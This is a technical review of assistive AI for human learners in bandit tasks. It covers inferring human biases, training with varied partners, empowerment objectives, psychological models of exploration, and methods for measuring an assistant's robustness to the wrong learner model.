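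A list of candidate rules may leave out the way a real person behaves. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the decision procedure itself. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour, with layers that are modelled on the steps of a planning calculation. They first adjusted the network until it reproduced a person's behaviour, then held it fixed and adjusted the reward function to explain behaviour on new maps.

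Because many combinations of preferences and procedure fit the same behaviour, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that the person plans the same way on all similar maps. In one version, the program was also given the rewards on 7,000 maps and had to infer them on another 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards, but people were assumed to be close to optimal, so the program started from a network trained to plan optimally.

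They tested both versions on 12 simulated people in gridworlds. Six planned without noise. One of these planned optimally, and the other five each had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The remaining six were noisy copies of the first six. The scores below are the reward earned by acting on the inferred preferences, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages for each group of six are calculated from the paper's individual results.

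| Model of the person | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal, exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Assumed optimal, network | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational, network | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learned, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting near optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the procedure helps, but that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit. This holds for the people without noise, where the exact planner beats both learned models for all six, including the five whose biases it ignores. With noisy people, the exact planner's score falls by half and the learned models do far better. Much of the score of the version that knew no rewards depended on its near-optimal starting assumption, without which it scored only about 3 per cent.

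These simulated people knew what they wanted and differed only in how they planned. To use the same approach with learners, researchers could have people play bandits with known rewards, learn how they explore, and then use that to interpret their choices at the desk. This would work only if people explore desk layouts the same way they explore a game with points. The method would also have to work with far less data per person, since people won't play 7,000 games to get a better desk layout.

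### Training with many kinds of partner

Designers can also expose an assistant to many different partners and let it adapt to them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players make and deliver soup. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages.

1. The program trains 32 players separately, each with a copy of itself. It saves each player at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. These saved versions make a pool of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill.
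2. It trains a new player to do well with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer change, so the new player has to adapt to them.

Including less skilled partners in the training pool greatly improved the results. With a partner that imitated human players, the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained players. With a partner that moved at random, it delivered 8.6, compared with 1.0. Varying the partners' network design helped only when the pool had no earlier versions of the partners.

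In a study with 114 people, the player trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than three alternatives, and participants preferred it to all three. One alternative had practised with a model of human play, but the researchers fitted that model to half of a small set of games, five for each kitchen. The study therefore doesn't show that practising with varied partners is better than practising with a good human model.

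Designers also have to decide which partners to include in the pool. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) adapts the idea to collect training data for a program that predicts a partner's intentions. It assumes that people have some basic skill, so it leaves out untrained players and uses versions that reach 35, 70 and 100 per cent of the best score.

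The saved versions of a half-trained cook differ from a human learner because their skill is fixed, whereas a learner improves during the game, partly because of what the assistant does. Strouse and colleagues also point out that their method needs a known, fixed reward function, such as the shared goal of delivering soup in Overcooked, and does not teach the player to infer preferences.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, come closer by training their system with simulated partners who learn. The system teaches people to fly racing drones by blending an expert's commands with the learner's. Each simulated learner gains or loses skill after each success or failure, at rates that are redrawn for every episode. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes with the coach cut lap times by 27.9 per cent on average, compared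 with 11.3 and 6.2 per cent for two other coaching methods. The simulated learners still share the same basic model, in which they aim for the expert's action with noise that falls as their skill rises, and differ only in their parameters.

The work of Wang and colleagues also raises an objection to judging assistants by reward alone. They warn that constant help can make people dependent and stop them from improving, so they reward the coach for increases in the learner's own skill. Regret in the assistive bandit does not measure that skill. For example, a win-stay-lose-shift learner would go back to losing 0.14 a day if the assistant disappeared.

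In the assistive bandit, training with a varied pool would need only a small change to Chan's method. Before each run, the program would draw a learning rule and its parameters, such as ε, the size of the uncertainty bonus, the amount of noise or the discount factor, and hide the rule from the network. The network already has a memory, so it could learn to recognise the rule from the first few proposals and adjust its help. It would learn to approximate the best use of the joint posterior, with the mix of learners in the pool as the prior $P(\rho)$. A designer who fills the pool with equal numbers of each rule therefore implicitly assumes that the rules are equally common.

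The pool would also need variety within each rule. If every epsilon-greedy learner had ε = 0.1, the network could come to depend on that value. The proposals would also have to reveal the rule early, because an assistant that takes 20 rounds of a 50-round run to identify the learner has only 30 left to use what it has found. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with bandit learners.

### Choosing among imperfect assistants

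A designer who doesn't know the person's learning rule and can't train a new assistant still has to choose an assistant. The cross-test by Chan and colleagues gives the change in reward for six kinds of people with each of six trained assistants. Copying the person's proposals is a seventh option, which by definition leaves the reward unchanged. The table below compares the seven options by three criteria. The average gives the six kinds of people equal weight. The shortfall is how much less a person gains than they would with the best of the seven options for them.

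| Assistant | Average change | Worst change | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for epsilon-greedy | +0.72 | −1.09 | 2.81 |
| Trained for win-stay-lose-shift | +0.59 | −1.19 | 3.70 |
| Trained for Thompson sampling | +0.37 | −2.18 | 4.31 |
| Trained for upper-credible-limit | +0.20 | −2.20 | 4.33 |
| Trained for the Gittins index | −1.15 | −3.09 | 5.96 |
| Trained for a noisy expert | −0.81 | −3.95 | 6.08 |
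| Copies the person | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |

The assistant trained for epsilon-greedy has the best average and the smallest maximum shortfall, which occurs with the win-stay-lose-shift learner. Copying has the best worst case because every trained assistant makes at least one learner worse off. Choosing by worst case therefore means offering no assistance, which is sensible for a product that must never do harm but not very useful to someone who wants help.

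The choice between these two depends mainly on how common Gittins learners are, since they are the only one of the six types that does worse with the epsilon-greedy assistant. That assistant has the better average if Gittins learners make up less than about half of all users and the other five types are equally common.

Its lead over the other trained assistants is much easier to overturn. If the share of win-stay-lose-shift learners rises from one in six to just over one in five, with the other types still equally common, the assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift comes out ahead. A designer would need to know a good deal about how people learn before relying on the average.

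Choosing the assistant at random can reduce the largest shortfall. Before each run, a program could pick the epsilon-greedy assistant with probability 0.64 and the win-stay-lose-shift assistant otherwise. No kind of person would then have an expected shortfall above about 1.8, compared with 2.81 for the best single assistant, because the two assistants do badly with different people. The average would fall only slightly, to 0.67. But each person would still get one assistant for the whole run, and it may be the one that works less well for them.

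All these figures are affected by the training errors in the cross-test, and a rule outside the six tested could give a worse result than any of them. Only the zero for copying holds for everyone, including people whose rule no researcher has thought of. If an assistant could recognise each person immediately and switch to the best of the seven options, the average gain would be 1.75. Always using the epsilon-greedy assistant loses about one good day in 50 by comparison, which is roughly the most that better inference or a more varied pool could recover by choosing among these assistants.

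### Keeping options open

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose that an assistant should increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of inferring what they want. They measure control by empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's next $T$ actions could carry about the state $S_T$ in which they end up:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A_1,\ldots,A_T \mid s)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s).$$

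If each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can reach. Opening a door increases empowerment only if the person can fit through it and it leads somewhere they could not already go. The assistant's reward is the person's empowerment plus terms for any general requirements, such as avoiding collisions.

In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a gridworld, and an assistant that didn't know the person's goal could move the blocks. When the person started in the centre, an assistant that inferred the goal from a list of two candidates always succeeded if the true goal was on the list. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent if the true goal was missing, and to 50 per cent if every square was a candidate. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no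 further clue. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the list of two included the true goal.

Calculating empowerment exactly is slow in continuous tasks, so Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final states in simulated runs. They report that this version improved people's success in Lunar Lander, where the assistant learned to keep the craft stable. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proposes a different practical method.

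This 2024 paper trains the assistant with two learned scores for each state that the assistant and the person later reach. One score takes the person's action into account and the other leaves it out. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores, so the reward is higher when the person's actions affect what happens.

An assistant of this kind helps very little in the assistive bandit, although it is attractive for someone who is still finding out what they like because it needs no learning rule. If the assistant copies the person's proposals, their choice among four arms determines which arm it pulls, and their empowerment over one round is 2 bits, the maximum. Every override reduces their control, including a forced trial that would show them something better. An assistant that always swapped the arms in the same way would also score 2 bits, because empowerment doesn't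 measure whether the person gets what they asked for.

Empowerment can help more when options are missing, such as when the desk is too heavy to move or the person can't reach the cable. But someone who gave up on a good layout after one bad day can already go back to it, and needs a reason to try it again. Du and colleagues find that inferring the goal works better when the list of goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods. For a learner, an assistant might keep options open early on and act on inferred preferences once there is enough evidence.

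Giving one person more control can take control away from someone else. In a shared office, for example, raising one person's desk as high as they like may block someone else's window. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect by placing a bystander in gridworlds where an assistant helped one user. The bystander lost control in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated environments, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities.

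### When both sides learn by design

The designs so far take the person's behaviour as given, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues design learning algorithms for both the human and the assistant. In their repeated games, the human knows the current preference, the assistant responds to the human's action, and both see the reward. A pair of fixed policies specifies the human's action for each preference and the assistant's response to each action. The researchers compare the total reward the human and assistant obtain with 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best such pair of policies would have obtained in hindsight.

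They prove that the pair's shortfall from this benchmark grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If the two agree beforehand on a code that lets the human announce a new policy, the rate improves to $\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee still allows the pair to end up with only 0.51 per round when the best policies earn 0.8.

The 63 per cent comes from the difficulty of searching for the best pair of policies. With ten preferences, ten human actions and ten responses, there are $10^{20}$ pairs to consider. The assistant's policy is a set of action-response pairs, and the human picks the best one for their current preference. Each new action-response pair adds less when the set already contains good ones, and efficient algorithms can use these diminishing returns to reach 63 per cent of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues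 prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The human's algorithm uses past preferences to calculate a good pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, and follows the human's policy. It rarely changes policy, so the assistant has time to learn what each human action means. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of these actions and learns from the rewards which response works best. It can use any learning algorithm that adapts well enough to occasional changes. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the assistant's exact learning rule, but a person who is still learning needs an assistant that is robust to the person's own learning rule.

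At the desk, the assistant doesn't see the reward, the person doesn't know their preference, and nobody has given them an algorithm to follow. The theorem still wouldn't apply if we treated the person's current beliefs, which they do know, as their preference. It requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the interaction starts, and a learner's beliefs depend on which layouts the assistant sets up. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are fundamental limits to what a pair can learn when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

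## How people learn in bandit tasks

A designer who builds an assistant around one learning rule, or trains it on several, is making an assumption about how people learn. Psychologists have studied how people learn by having them play bandit tasks for points. The researchers can see both the choices and the rewards, which makes the learning rule much easier to infer than it would be for an assistant that sees only the choices.

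### Fitting a rule to choices

When the rewards are on record, the likelihood of a rule no longer needs a sum over unseen rewards. Write $\phi$ for the rule's parameters, such as ε. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the rule gave to each choice:

$$L(\phi) = \prod_t H_\phi(a_t \mid a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

The researcher finds the parameters that make this product largest, does the same for other rules, and compares the results.

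Strict win-stay-lose-shift gives zero probability to any choice that breaks the rule, so a single slip would rule out the strategy. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, therefore added an accuracy parameter λ, the probability that the player does what the rule prescribes rather than the opposite. Suppose someone plays 15 rounds with four arms, repeats an arm after seven of eight successes, and switches arms after four of six failures. They followed the rule in 11 of the 14 choices after the first, so the best-fitting λ is 0.79. At that value, their choices are about 770 times as probable as under random guessing.

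This figure overstates the evidence for the rule, because the researcher picked λ after seeing the choices. A rule with more parameters can fit more chance patterns in the choices. The researcher can correct for this by averaging the likelihood over all values of λ instead of taking the best one, which lowers the ratio to about 200, or by fitting the parameters on some games and testing them on others.

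Even a rule that is favored 200 to 1 over another can predict poorly. In this example, it gives a typical choice a probability of only 0.40, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Small advantages multiply over many choices, so researchers can be almost certain that one rule is better than another when neither predicts the next choice well. The comparison also covers only the rules the researchers tested, and the best of them may still be wrong.

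### One data set, two answers

Steyvers and colleagues had 451 people at the University of Amsterdam play 20 games each, with four arms and 15 rounds per game. The screen showed how often each arm had succeeded and failed, so players did not have to remember the results. The researchers compared four strategies: guessing, win-stay-lose-shift, a rule that usually picks the arm with the best record (much like epsilon-greedy), and an optimal planner that works backwards from the last round. The planner's starting beliefs about how generous the arms are could vary from person to person.

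Win-stay-lose-shift was the best fit for about half the players. Most of the others were divided fairly evenly between the best-record rule and the optimal planner, and very few people seemed to be guessing. These shares hardly changed when the researchers tried eight other prior assumptions about how accurately people follow a rule.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested the method on simulated players. It correctly identified 98 per cent of those who guessed and all of those who followed one of the other three rules. But every simulated player followed one of the four rules without error, so the test shows only that the method can tell the rules apart. It doesn't show that real people use any of them.

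A later analysis of the same games reached a different answer. Zhang and Yu, in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, fitted each rule to 19 of a person's games and used it to predict the choices in the remaining one. They added the knowledge-gradient rule, which Chan had used in his thesis. Write $m_k$ for the learner's estimate of arm $k$ and $n$ for the number of rounds that will follow this one. The learner picks the arm with the highest

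$$m_k + n\left(E\left[\max_j m'_j \mid \text{pull } k\right] - \max_j m_j\right),$$

where $m'_j$ are the estimates after the pull. The term in brackets is the expected improvement in the best estimate.

At the desk, the person has estimates of 0.60 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.50 for the untried C. One more day with A or B would teach them nothing useful, because no result would make another option look better than A. A good day with C has a probability of one half and would raise C's estimate to 0.67, which is 0.07 above A's. Trying C is therefore worth 0.50 + 0.033$n$, where $n$ is the number of days that follow, compared with 0.60 for A. The person picks C if $n$ is more than three and A if it is less than three. None of the five rules in Chan and colleagues' main cross-test depends on the number of rounds left in this way.

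Zhang and Yu also allowed for forgetting, using a model in which the player acts as if each arm's success rate might be redrawn before any round. The fitted probability of a redraw was 0.19, or about once every five rounds, although the experimenters had told the players that the rates were fixed.

The knowledge-gradient rule with forgetting predicted the held-out choices best. Adding forgetting clearly improved the epsilon-greedy rule's predictions, but the improvement was barely significant for the knowledge-gradient rule (p = 0.048) and not significant for the optimal planner, so the paper's claim that forgetting made every rule predict much better is too strong. When Zhang and Yu fitted the parameters separately for each person, epsilon-greedy with forgetting predicted almost as well as the knowledge gradient. People's early choices were closer to epsilon-greedy and their later ones to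 the knowledge gradient, so a person may change rules during a 15-round game.

Win-stay-lose-shift did well in the earlier analysis but not in Zhang and Yu's later one. Their version had no accuracy parameter, so it scored zero whenever someone left an arm after a success, which people often did. The earlier analysis also didn't include a forgetful rule among those it compared. Someone who forgets quickly reacts mostly to the latest result, so win-stay-lose-shift may have been the closest description available. Even the winning rule in the later analysis misjudged how often people stay with an arm after a success.

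### What this means for the choice of assistant

The two answers lead to different choices of assistant. Suppose half of all users follow win-stay-lose-shift, a quarter are epsilon-greedy and a quarter are close to optimal, like the Gittins learner. Based on the gains in Chan and colleagues' cross-test, the assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift would add an average of 1.66 successes per run, and the one trained for epsilon-greedy would add 0.73. If most people follow the knowledge-gradient rule instead, the choice of assistant may make little difference. In Chan's thesis, no assistant changed that learner's score by more than 0.08, though the simulated learner did not forget.

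An assistant built for strict win-stay-lose-shift can still find the best arm if the person's only departures from the rule are occasional slips. If the person follows the rule with probability λ, the assistant infers a success rate of λμ + (1 − λ)(1 − μ) for an arm whose true rate is μ. At λ = 0.8, the three desk layouts appear to succeed 50, 38 and 62 per cent of the time, instead of 50, 30 and 70. The layouts are still ranked correctly, but the assistant needs more days to find the best one.

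Forgetting is more serious because it can make the assistant fail if it arranges forced trials less and less often and otherwise follows the most frequent proposal. That assistant's guarantee requires the person to favour the arm with the best record. With the values that Zhang and Yu fitted, one good day with a new layout raises a person's estimate from 0.38 to 0.61, but half of that increase disappears after a little over three days without using the layout.

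Between forced trials, a forgetful person behaves much like a win-stay-lose-shift learner. If the assistant favours A, the person proposes A again after each good day, and after a bad day the person has forgotten too much about B and C for C to have a lasting advantage. As forced trials become rarer, the person remembers C on a shrinking share of days, so the assistant can stay with A forever.

### Where the upper-credible-limit rule comes from

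Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, designed the upper-credible-limit rule to reproduce five features of human choice that earlier studies had reported: prior knowledge, a bonus for uncertainty, noise, sensitivity to the number of rounds, and a sense of which arms resemble each other. In round $t$, an arm with estimate $m$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ scores

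$$Q = m + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{Kt}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and $K$ is a constant. With the value of $K$ in their theorems, the bonus is 0.7 standard deviations in the first round and 2.8 in the ninetieth. The learner then picks each arm with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/v}$, where the temperature $v$ sets the noise.

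The researchers recruited 417 people online, of whom 326 played a standard bandit. It had 100 arms in a ten-by-ten grid but only 90 rounds, so nobody could try every arm. Neighbouring arms gave similar rewards, which averaged 30 points and reached a maximum of about 60. The researchers sorted the players by the shape of their regret curves. Regret grew linearly for 59.2 per cent of them, as a power of time for 19.3 per cent and logarithmically for 21.5 per cent. The three groups were indistinguishable for roughly the first 30 choices.

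Players who follow the same rule can do well or badly. A simulated player who treated all squares as unrelated had linear regret. Another, who expected neighbouring squares to be alike and chose with less noise, had logarithmic regret and lost less than a third as much. A designer who knows that someone follows this rule, but not what their prior beliefs are, therefore knows little about how well they learn.

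However, Reverdy and colleagues chose these parameters to match the shape of the regret curves and did not fit the rule to individual choices. Many rules have linear regret, including win-stay-lose-shift and epsilon-greedy. The simulations are therefore consistent with people following the upper-credible-limit rule, but are weak evidence for it.

The paper may also help explain why the simulated upper-credible-limit learner gained from an assistant trained for experts. Reverdy and colleagues used a temperature of 4 for their poor player, in a game that paid up to about 60 points. If Chan and colleagues applied the same formula and temperature to arms that paid 0 or 1, their learner chose almost at random. That would support the explanation that the assistant helped by averaging out noise.

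### Two reasons to try something else

A person may choose an arm other than the one they rate highest to learn more about it (directed exploration) or because their choices are partly random (random exploration). The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary bandit tasks because people mostly pull the arms they like, so the arms they know least about are usually also the ones they rate lower.

*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) studies exploration with the Horizon Task, a game with two arms in which the experimenter dictates the first four pulls. In some games the player sees one result from one arm and three from the other, and in others two from each. The player then makes either one free choice or six. A player with only one choice has no later choice in which to use what it reveals, so any extra exploration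 in the longer games must come from the prospect of using what they learn.

Wilson and colleagues tested how people's first free choice changed when five more would follow. They measured directed exploration by the increase in choices of the less familiar arm, and random exploration by the increase in choices of the arm with the lower average when people knew both arms equally well. They found both increases and concluded that people can control how variable their choices are as well as how much information they seek. The standard epsilon-greedy rule cannot reproduce this result because ε does not depend on how many rounds remain.

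Gershman proposed a way to combine the two in 2018. For two arms with estimates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and uncertainties $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the probability of picking the first is

$$\Phi\!\left(w_1(m_1-m_2) + w_2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2) + w_3\,\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right).$$

The second term adds a bonus for the less certain arm, as in the upper-credible-limit rule. The third term alone, with $w_3 = 1$, is Thompson sampling. If the first arm leads by 1 point and both arms' uncertainties rise from 1 to 3, a Thompson sampler's probability of picking the first arm falls from 76 to 59 per cent. The bonus term stays at zero because the arms are equally uncertain. In Gershman's experiments, people's choices fitted a mixture of the two rules.

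An assistant trained for either pure rule would then have a slightly wrong model of nearly everyone. This may not matter much, since the assistants trained for Thompson sampling and for the upper-credible-limit rule had very similar effects on most learners in the cross-test. A harder problem is that people explore more when they expect to benefit for longer. Someone moving to another office next week has less reason to try new layouts than someone who has just arrived, and the assistant may be unable to distinguish them.

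People also differ in how much they use each kind of exploration. In two studies with 985 participants, Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, found that people mix directed, random and undirected exploration, and that those prone to the physical symptoms of anxiety use less of the directed kind. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* found no such link to personality or psychiatric measures. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* reports less random exploration in older adults. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* found that people also use both directed and random exploration when trying to avoid losses, but favour the uncertain option more than they do when seeking gains.

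Tastes may also change, and people differ in how they respond to such changes. Yi, Steyvers and Lee (2009), in *Modeling Human Performance in Restless Bandits with Particle Filters*, gave people bandits whose success rates changed during play. Some people switched arms far more often than others, but one simple model accounted for most of the differences. A training pool might therefore represent many kinds of people by varying the parameters of a few rules.

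### Letting a program find the rule

All these studies compare rules that researchers wrote down in advance. More recent studies use the data to find the rule. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks of one to four units to predict the choices of people and animals in reward-learning tasks. The networks predicted choices better than the usual models and were small enough for the researchers to examine what the networks had learned. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and revise short programs, and kept those that best predicted choices in bandits. These programs also predicted choices better than the best hand-written models.

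*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., 2025) introduced Centaur, a large language model trained on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised models did. Liu and Ding questioned whether Centaur understands the tasks. When they replaced the task instructions with an order to always give the same letter, Centaur still tended to predict what people had chosen under the original instructions.

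For assistance, this objection matters more than a small difference in accuracy. An assistant changes the task by overriding proposals and arranging trials, and a model that has learned the usual pattern of answers may not predict how people respond to those changes. These models could still be useful for training an assistant. Chan's method needs only a simulated person who turns past pulls and rewards into proposals, so a small network fitted to real players could replace a hand-written rule.

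### Whether advice changes the rule

Every rule so far describes people choosing alone. The experiment in which four programs took turns advising people gives some idea of what happens when they get help. Only the upper-confidence-bound program with the shrinking bonus lowered people's regret. People did worse with the ordinary version's suggestions than with no suggestions. Players who tried everything and then settled down had a regret of 16 with the shrinking-bonus program's help, compared with 22 for the program alone.

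In Pandya and colleagues' study, people's trust ratings fit how well they did with each program better than how well the program played alone. The average rating was 4.8 for the shrinking-bonus program, 4.2 for both the ordinary version and the epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.1, and 2.5 for the epsilon-greedy program with ε = 0.9. The two programs rated 4.2 helped people about equally, although one played much better alone. Pandya and colleagues report that people gave higher ratings to the programs that played better alone, but their figures do not quite support this.

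The shrinking-bonus program's advice mainly influenced people's later choices. People took about two and a half rounds to pick what the ε = 0.1 program suggested, whether or not they saw its advice, so the advice added little to what they already did.

Advice can influence people's later choices without changing their learning rule. Someone who takes one suggestion sees a reward they would otherwise have missed, and the same rule may then lead to different choices for the rest of the game. Pandya and colleagues used the shrinking-bonus rule to score each choice, given the pulls and rewards up to that point. People's first picks, which they made before seeing that round's suggestion, had a different pattern of scores from the choices they made when playing alone. The researchers conclude that advice altered people's strategies, but a fixed rule can also produce different average scores when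 advice leads people into different situations.

A stricter test would be to fit a rule to each person's unassisted choices and use it to predict their first picks with an adviser, given what they had seen. If the predictions were worse than for new unassisted games, the rule would probably have changed. There is some reason to expect this, because people in the Horizon Task adjust their exploration to the situation. Someone who notices that an assistant is trying out new options for them may well stop exploring themselves.

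An assistant with a correct model of the unassisted person could then misread them. Suppose the person at the desk has had one bad day with B, then two good days and a bad one with A, and has ten days left after the next one. If they were alone, they would follow the knowledge-gradient rule and propose the untried C. If they expect the assistant to try C anyway, they may propose A. An assistant that still assumes the unassisted rule would conclude with certainty that all three days with A went well, because the person would have preferred A to C only in that case. It would raise its estimate for A to 0.80, although the person's own estimate is 0.60, and would have less reason to try C.

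## How to measure robustness to the wrong learner

No model of how a person learns is sure to stay right once an assistant starts helping, so designers have to test the assistant on learners it was not built for. A good score may mean the assistant is robust, but it may also come from a learner who needed little help or from a lucky training run.

### Good estimates and good choices

The change in reward from adding an assistant equals the learner's regret without help minus the regret with it, so the two measures are equivalent for any one kind of learner. Across learners, they can rank results in opposite orders. In the cross-test by Chan and colleagues, the Gittins learner lost 0.71 in reward with the matching assistant and ended with a regret of about 3.9. The win-stay-lose-shift learner gained 0.80 from the assistant trained for Thompson sampling but ended with a regret of about 6.5.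 The change in reward is the better guide to whether to offer help, and regret measures how well the person does in the end.

Other measures score the assistant's inferences rather than its actions. Their results can differ from regret and from each other. Suppose someone always leaves a desk layout after a bad day but also leaves after half of the good ones. An assistant that assumes strict win-stay-lose-shift counts every departure as a bad day. After 20 days with each layout, it has recorded about 5 good days for A, 3 for B and 7 for C. The real numbers were about 10, 6 and 14, so its counts are too low even though it ranks the layouts correctly.

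A second assistant helps someone with the same tastes who actually follows win-stay-lose-shift, so it reads every reward correctly. But it has set up each layout on only eight days, and C has by chance had fewer good days than expected. It has recorded five good days for A, two for B and four for C. Both assistants started from flat beliefs.

| | Wrong rule, 20 days each | Right rule, 8 days each |
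|---|---|---|
| Estimates for A, B and C (true values 0.5, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.27, 0.18, 0.36 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Largest error in any value | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Log-density at the true values | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| Layout the assistant now prefers | C | A |
| Expected loss per day | 0 | 0.2 |

The assistant with the wrong rule has worse estimates but makes the better choice, and more data widens the gap. After 40 days with each layout, its log-density falls to −12.6, although it has become more likely to rank C first.

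The distance that Skalse and Abate use would agree with regret here. It ignores the scale of the rewards and any constant added to them. The first assistant's estimates are the true values shrunk and shifted, so their distance from the truth is zero. Whether zero is the right score depends on what the assistant will do next. If the person could exchange the desk for one that they know gives a good day 45 per cent of the time, the first assistant would recommend the exchange, and the person would lose 0.25 a day.

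Mutual information needs the most care. Chan and colleagues used it to describe how much a learner's choices reveal, which is valid because a simulation supplies the true probabilities. But Giles and Chan note that it is not a valid measure of an observer's performance when the observer's model is wrong. For those tests, they report the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function.

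A drop in the observer's uncertainty measures its confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. For example, the person with two new layouts used the first on Monday and again on Tuesday. An observer that assumed the person was a noisy expert gave odds of 361 to 1 that the first was better, which removed 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If the person was a Thompson sampler, the two choices justified removing only about 0.01 bits.

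Averages of any of these measures can hide a few very bad runs. For example, when the counting assistant overrode an epsilon-greedy learner's random picks, the pair got stuck with the wrong layout in about one run in six, and those runs alone made the average worse than with no help. A designer should therefore also report how often the pair settles on a wrong arm and how large the losses are in the worst runs.

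### Baselines and headroom

The win-stay-lose-shift learner's results show why one baseline is not enough. Suppose the assistant under test is the one trained for epsilon-greedy.

| Help for the win-stay-lose-shift learner | Regret over 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained for a noisy expert | 9.2 |
| No help, or an assistant that copies proposals | 7.3 |
| Assistant under test | 6.3 |
| Matching assistant | 3.5 |
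| For comparison: best unassisted learner | 3.2 |

The tested assistant looks excellent compared with the expert model but modest compared with no help. Comparing it with the matching assistant shows how much performance it loses by assuming the wrong learning rule.

Copying is the same as no help in this arrangement, but it is still worth running. If the two scores differ, the simulator has a bug, and if a trained network does worse than copying with the learner it was trained with, its training has failed. When the person and the assistant take turns, copying becomes a separate baseline in which the assistant repeats the person's last pull.

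The last row of the table determines the headroom, the amount by which help could lower a learner's regret. The win-stay-lose-shift learner had a headroom of about 4, and the matching assistant recovered about 93 per cent of it. The best unassisted learner, who follows the Gittins rule, had almost no headroom because its regret was already close to the lowest any pair can reach. However, an assistant that pulled arms at random would have raised that learner's regret from 3.2 to 15.

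A learner with no room to improve tests whether an assistant avoids interfering when help isn't needed. To distinguish between two helpful assistants, designers need learners who do badly on their own, or longer runs in which small daily losses add up.

The limit of 3.2 can also be too strict. A learner whose choices are very noisy hides part of what they have seen, so even a perfect assistant cannot reach the limit. The limit does not apply to a noisy expert, who starts below it with a regret of 1.5. The fairest approach is to calculate a separate limit for each learner, which is the result of the best possible assistant for that learner's own rule.

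### A wrong rule or a failed training run

On a small bandit that calculation is feasible. With two arms, each round adds one of two proposals and one of two pulls to the record, so after eight rounds there are $4^8 = 65{,}536$ possible records. A program can work backwards through them and find the best pull after each one. Write $V(\pi, B)$ for the expected reward when assistant $\pi$ helps a learner with rule $B$, $\pi^*_A$ for the exact best assistant for rule $A$, and $\hat\pi_A$ for the network trained on rule $A$. The shortfall then splits in two:

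$$V(\pi^*_B,B)-V(\hat\pi_A,B)=\underbrace{V(\pi^*_B,B)-V(\pi^*_A,B)}_{\text{wrong rule}}+\underbrace{V(\pi^*_A,B)-V(\hat\pi_A,B)}_{\text{imperfect training}}.$$

The first part is never negative, but the second can be, because a badly trained network may happen to suit the wrong learner better than the exact solution does. For instance, an assistant that has learned little and mostly copies proposals will look robust.

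An exact solution does not determine the response to a record that a learner with rule $A$ would never produce, because every response to it is equally good for $A$. A learner with rule $B$ may produce that record often, so the designer should either report the best and worst results over all such responses or fix a sensible default, such as copying the proposal.

For larger bandits, the alternative is to train each assistant several times from different random starting points. Chan and colleagues averaged each pairing over 100,000 runs, but those runs all tested the same trained network. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the spread of rewards between test runs, $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ the spread between the average scores of separately trained networks, $m$ the number of networks and $n$ the number of test runs for each. The standard error of the overall average is

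$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{mn}}.$$

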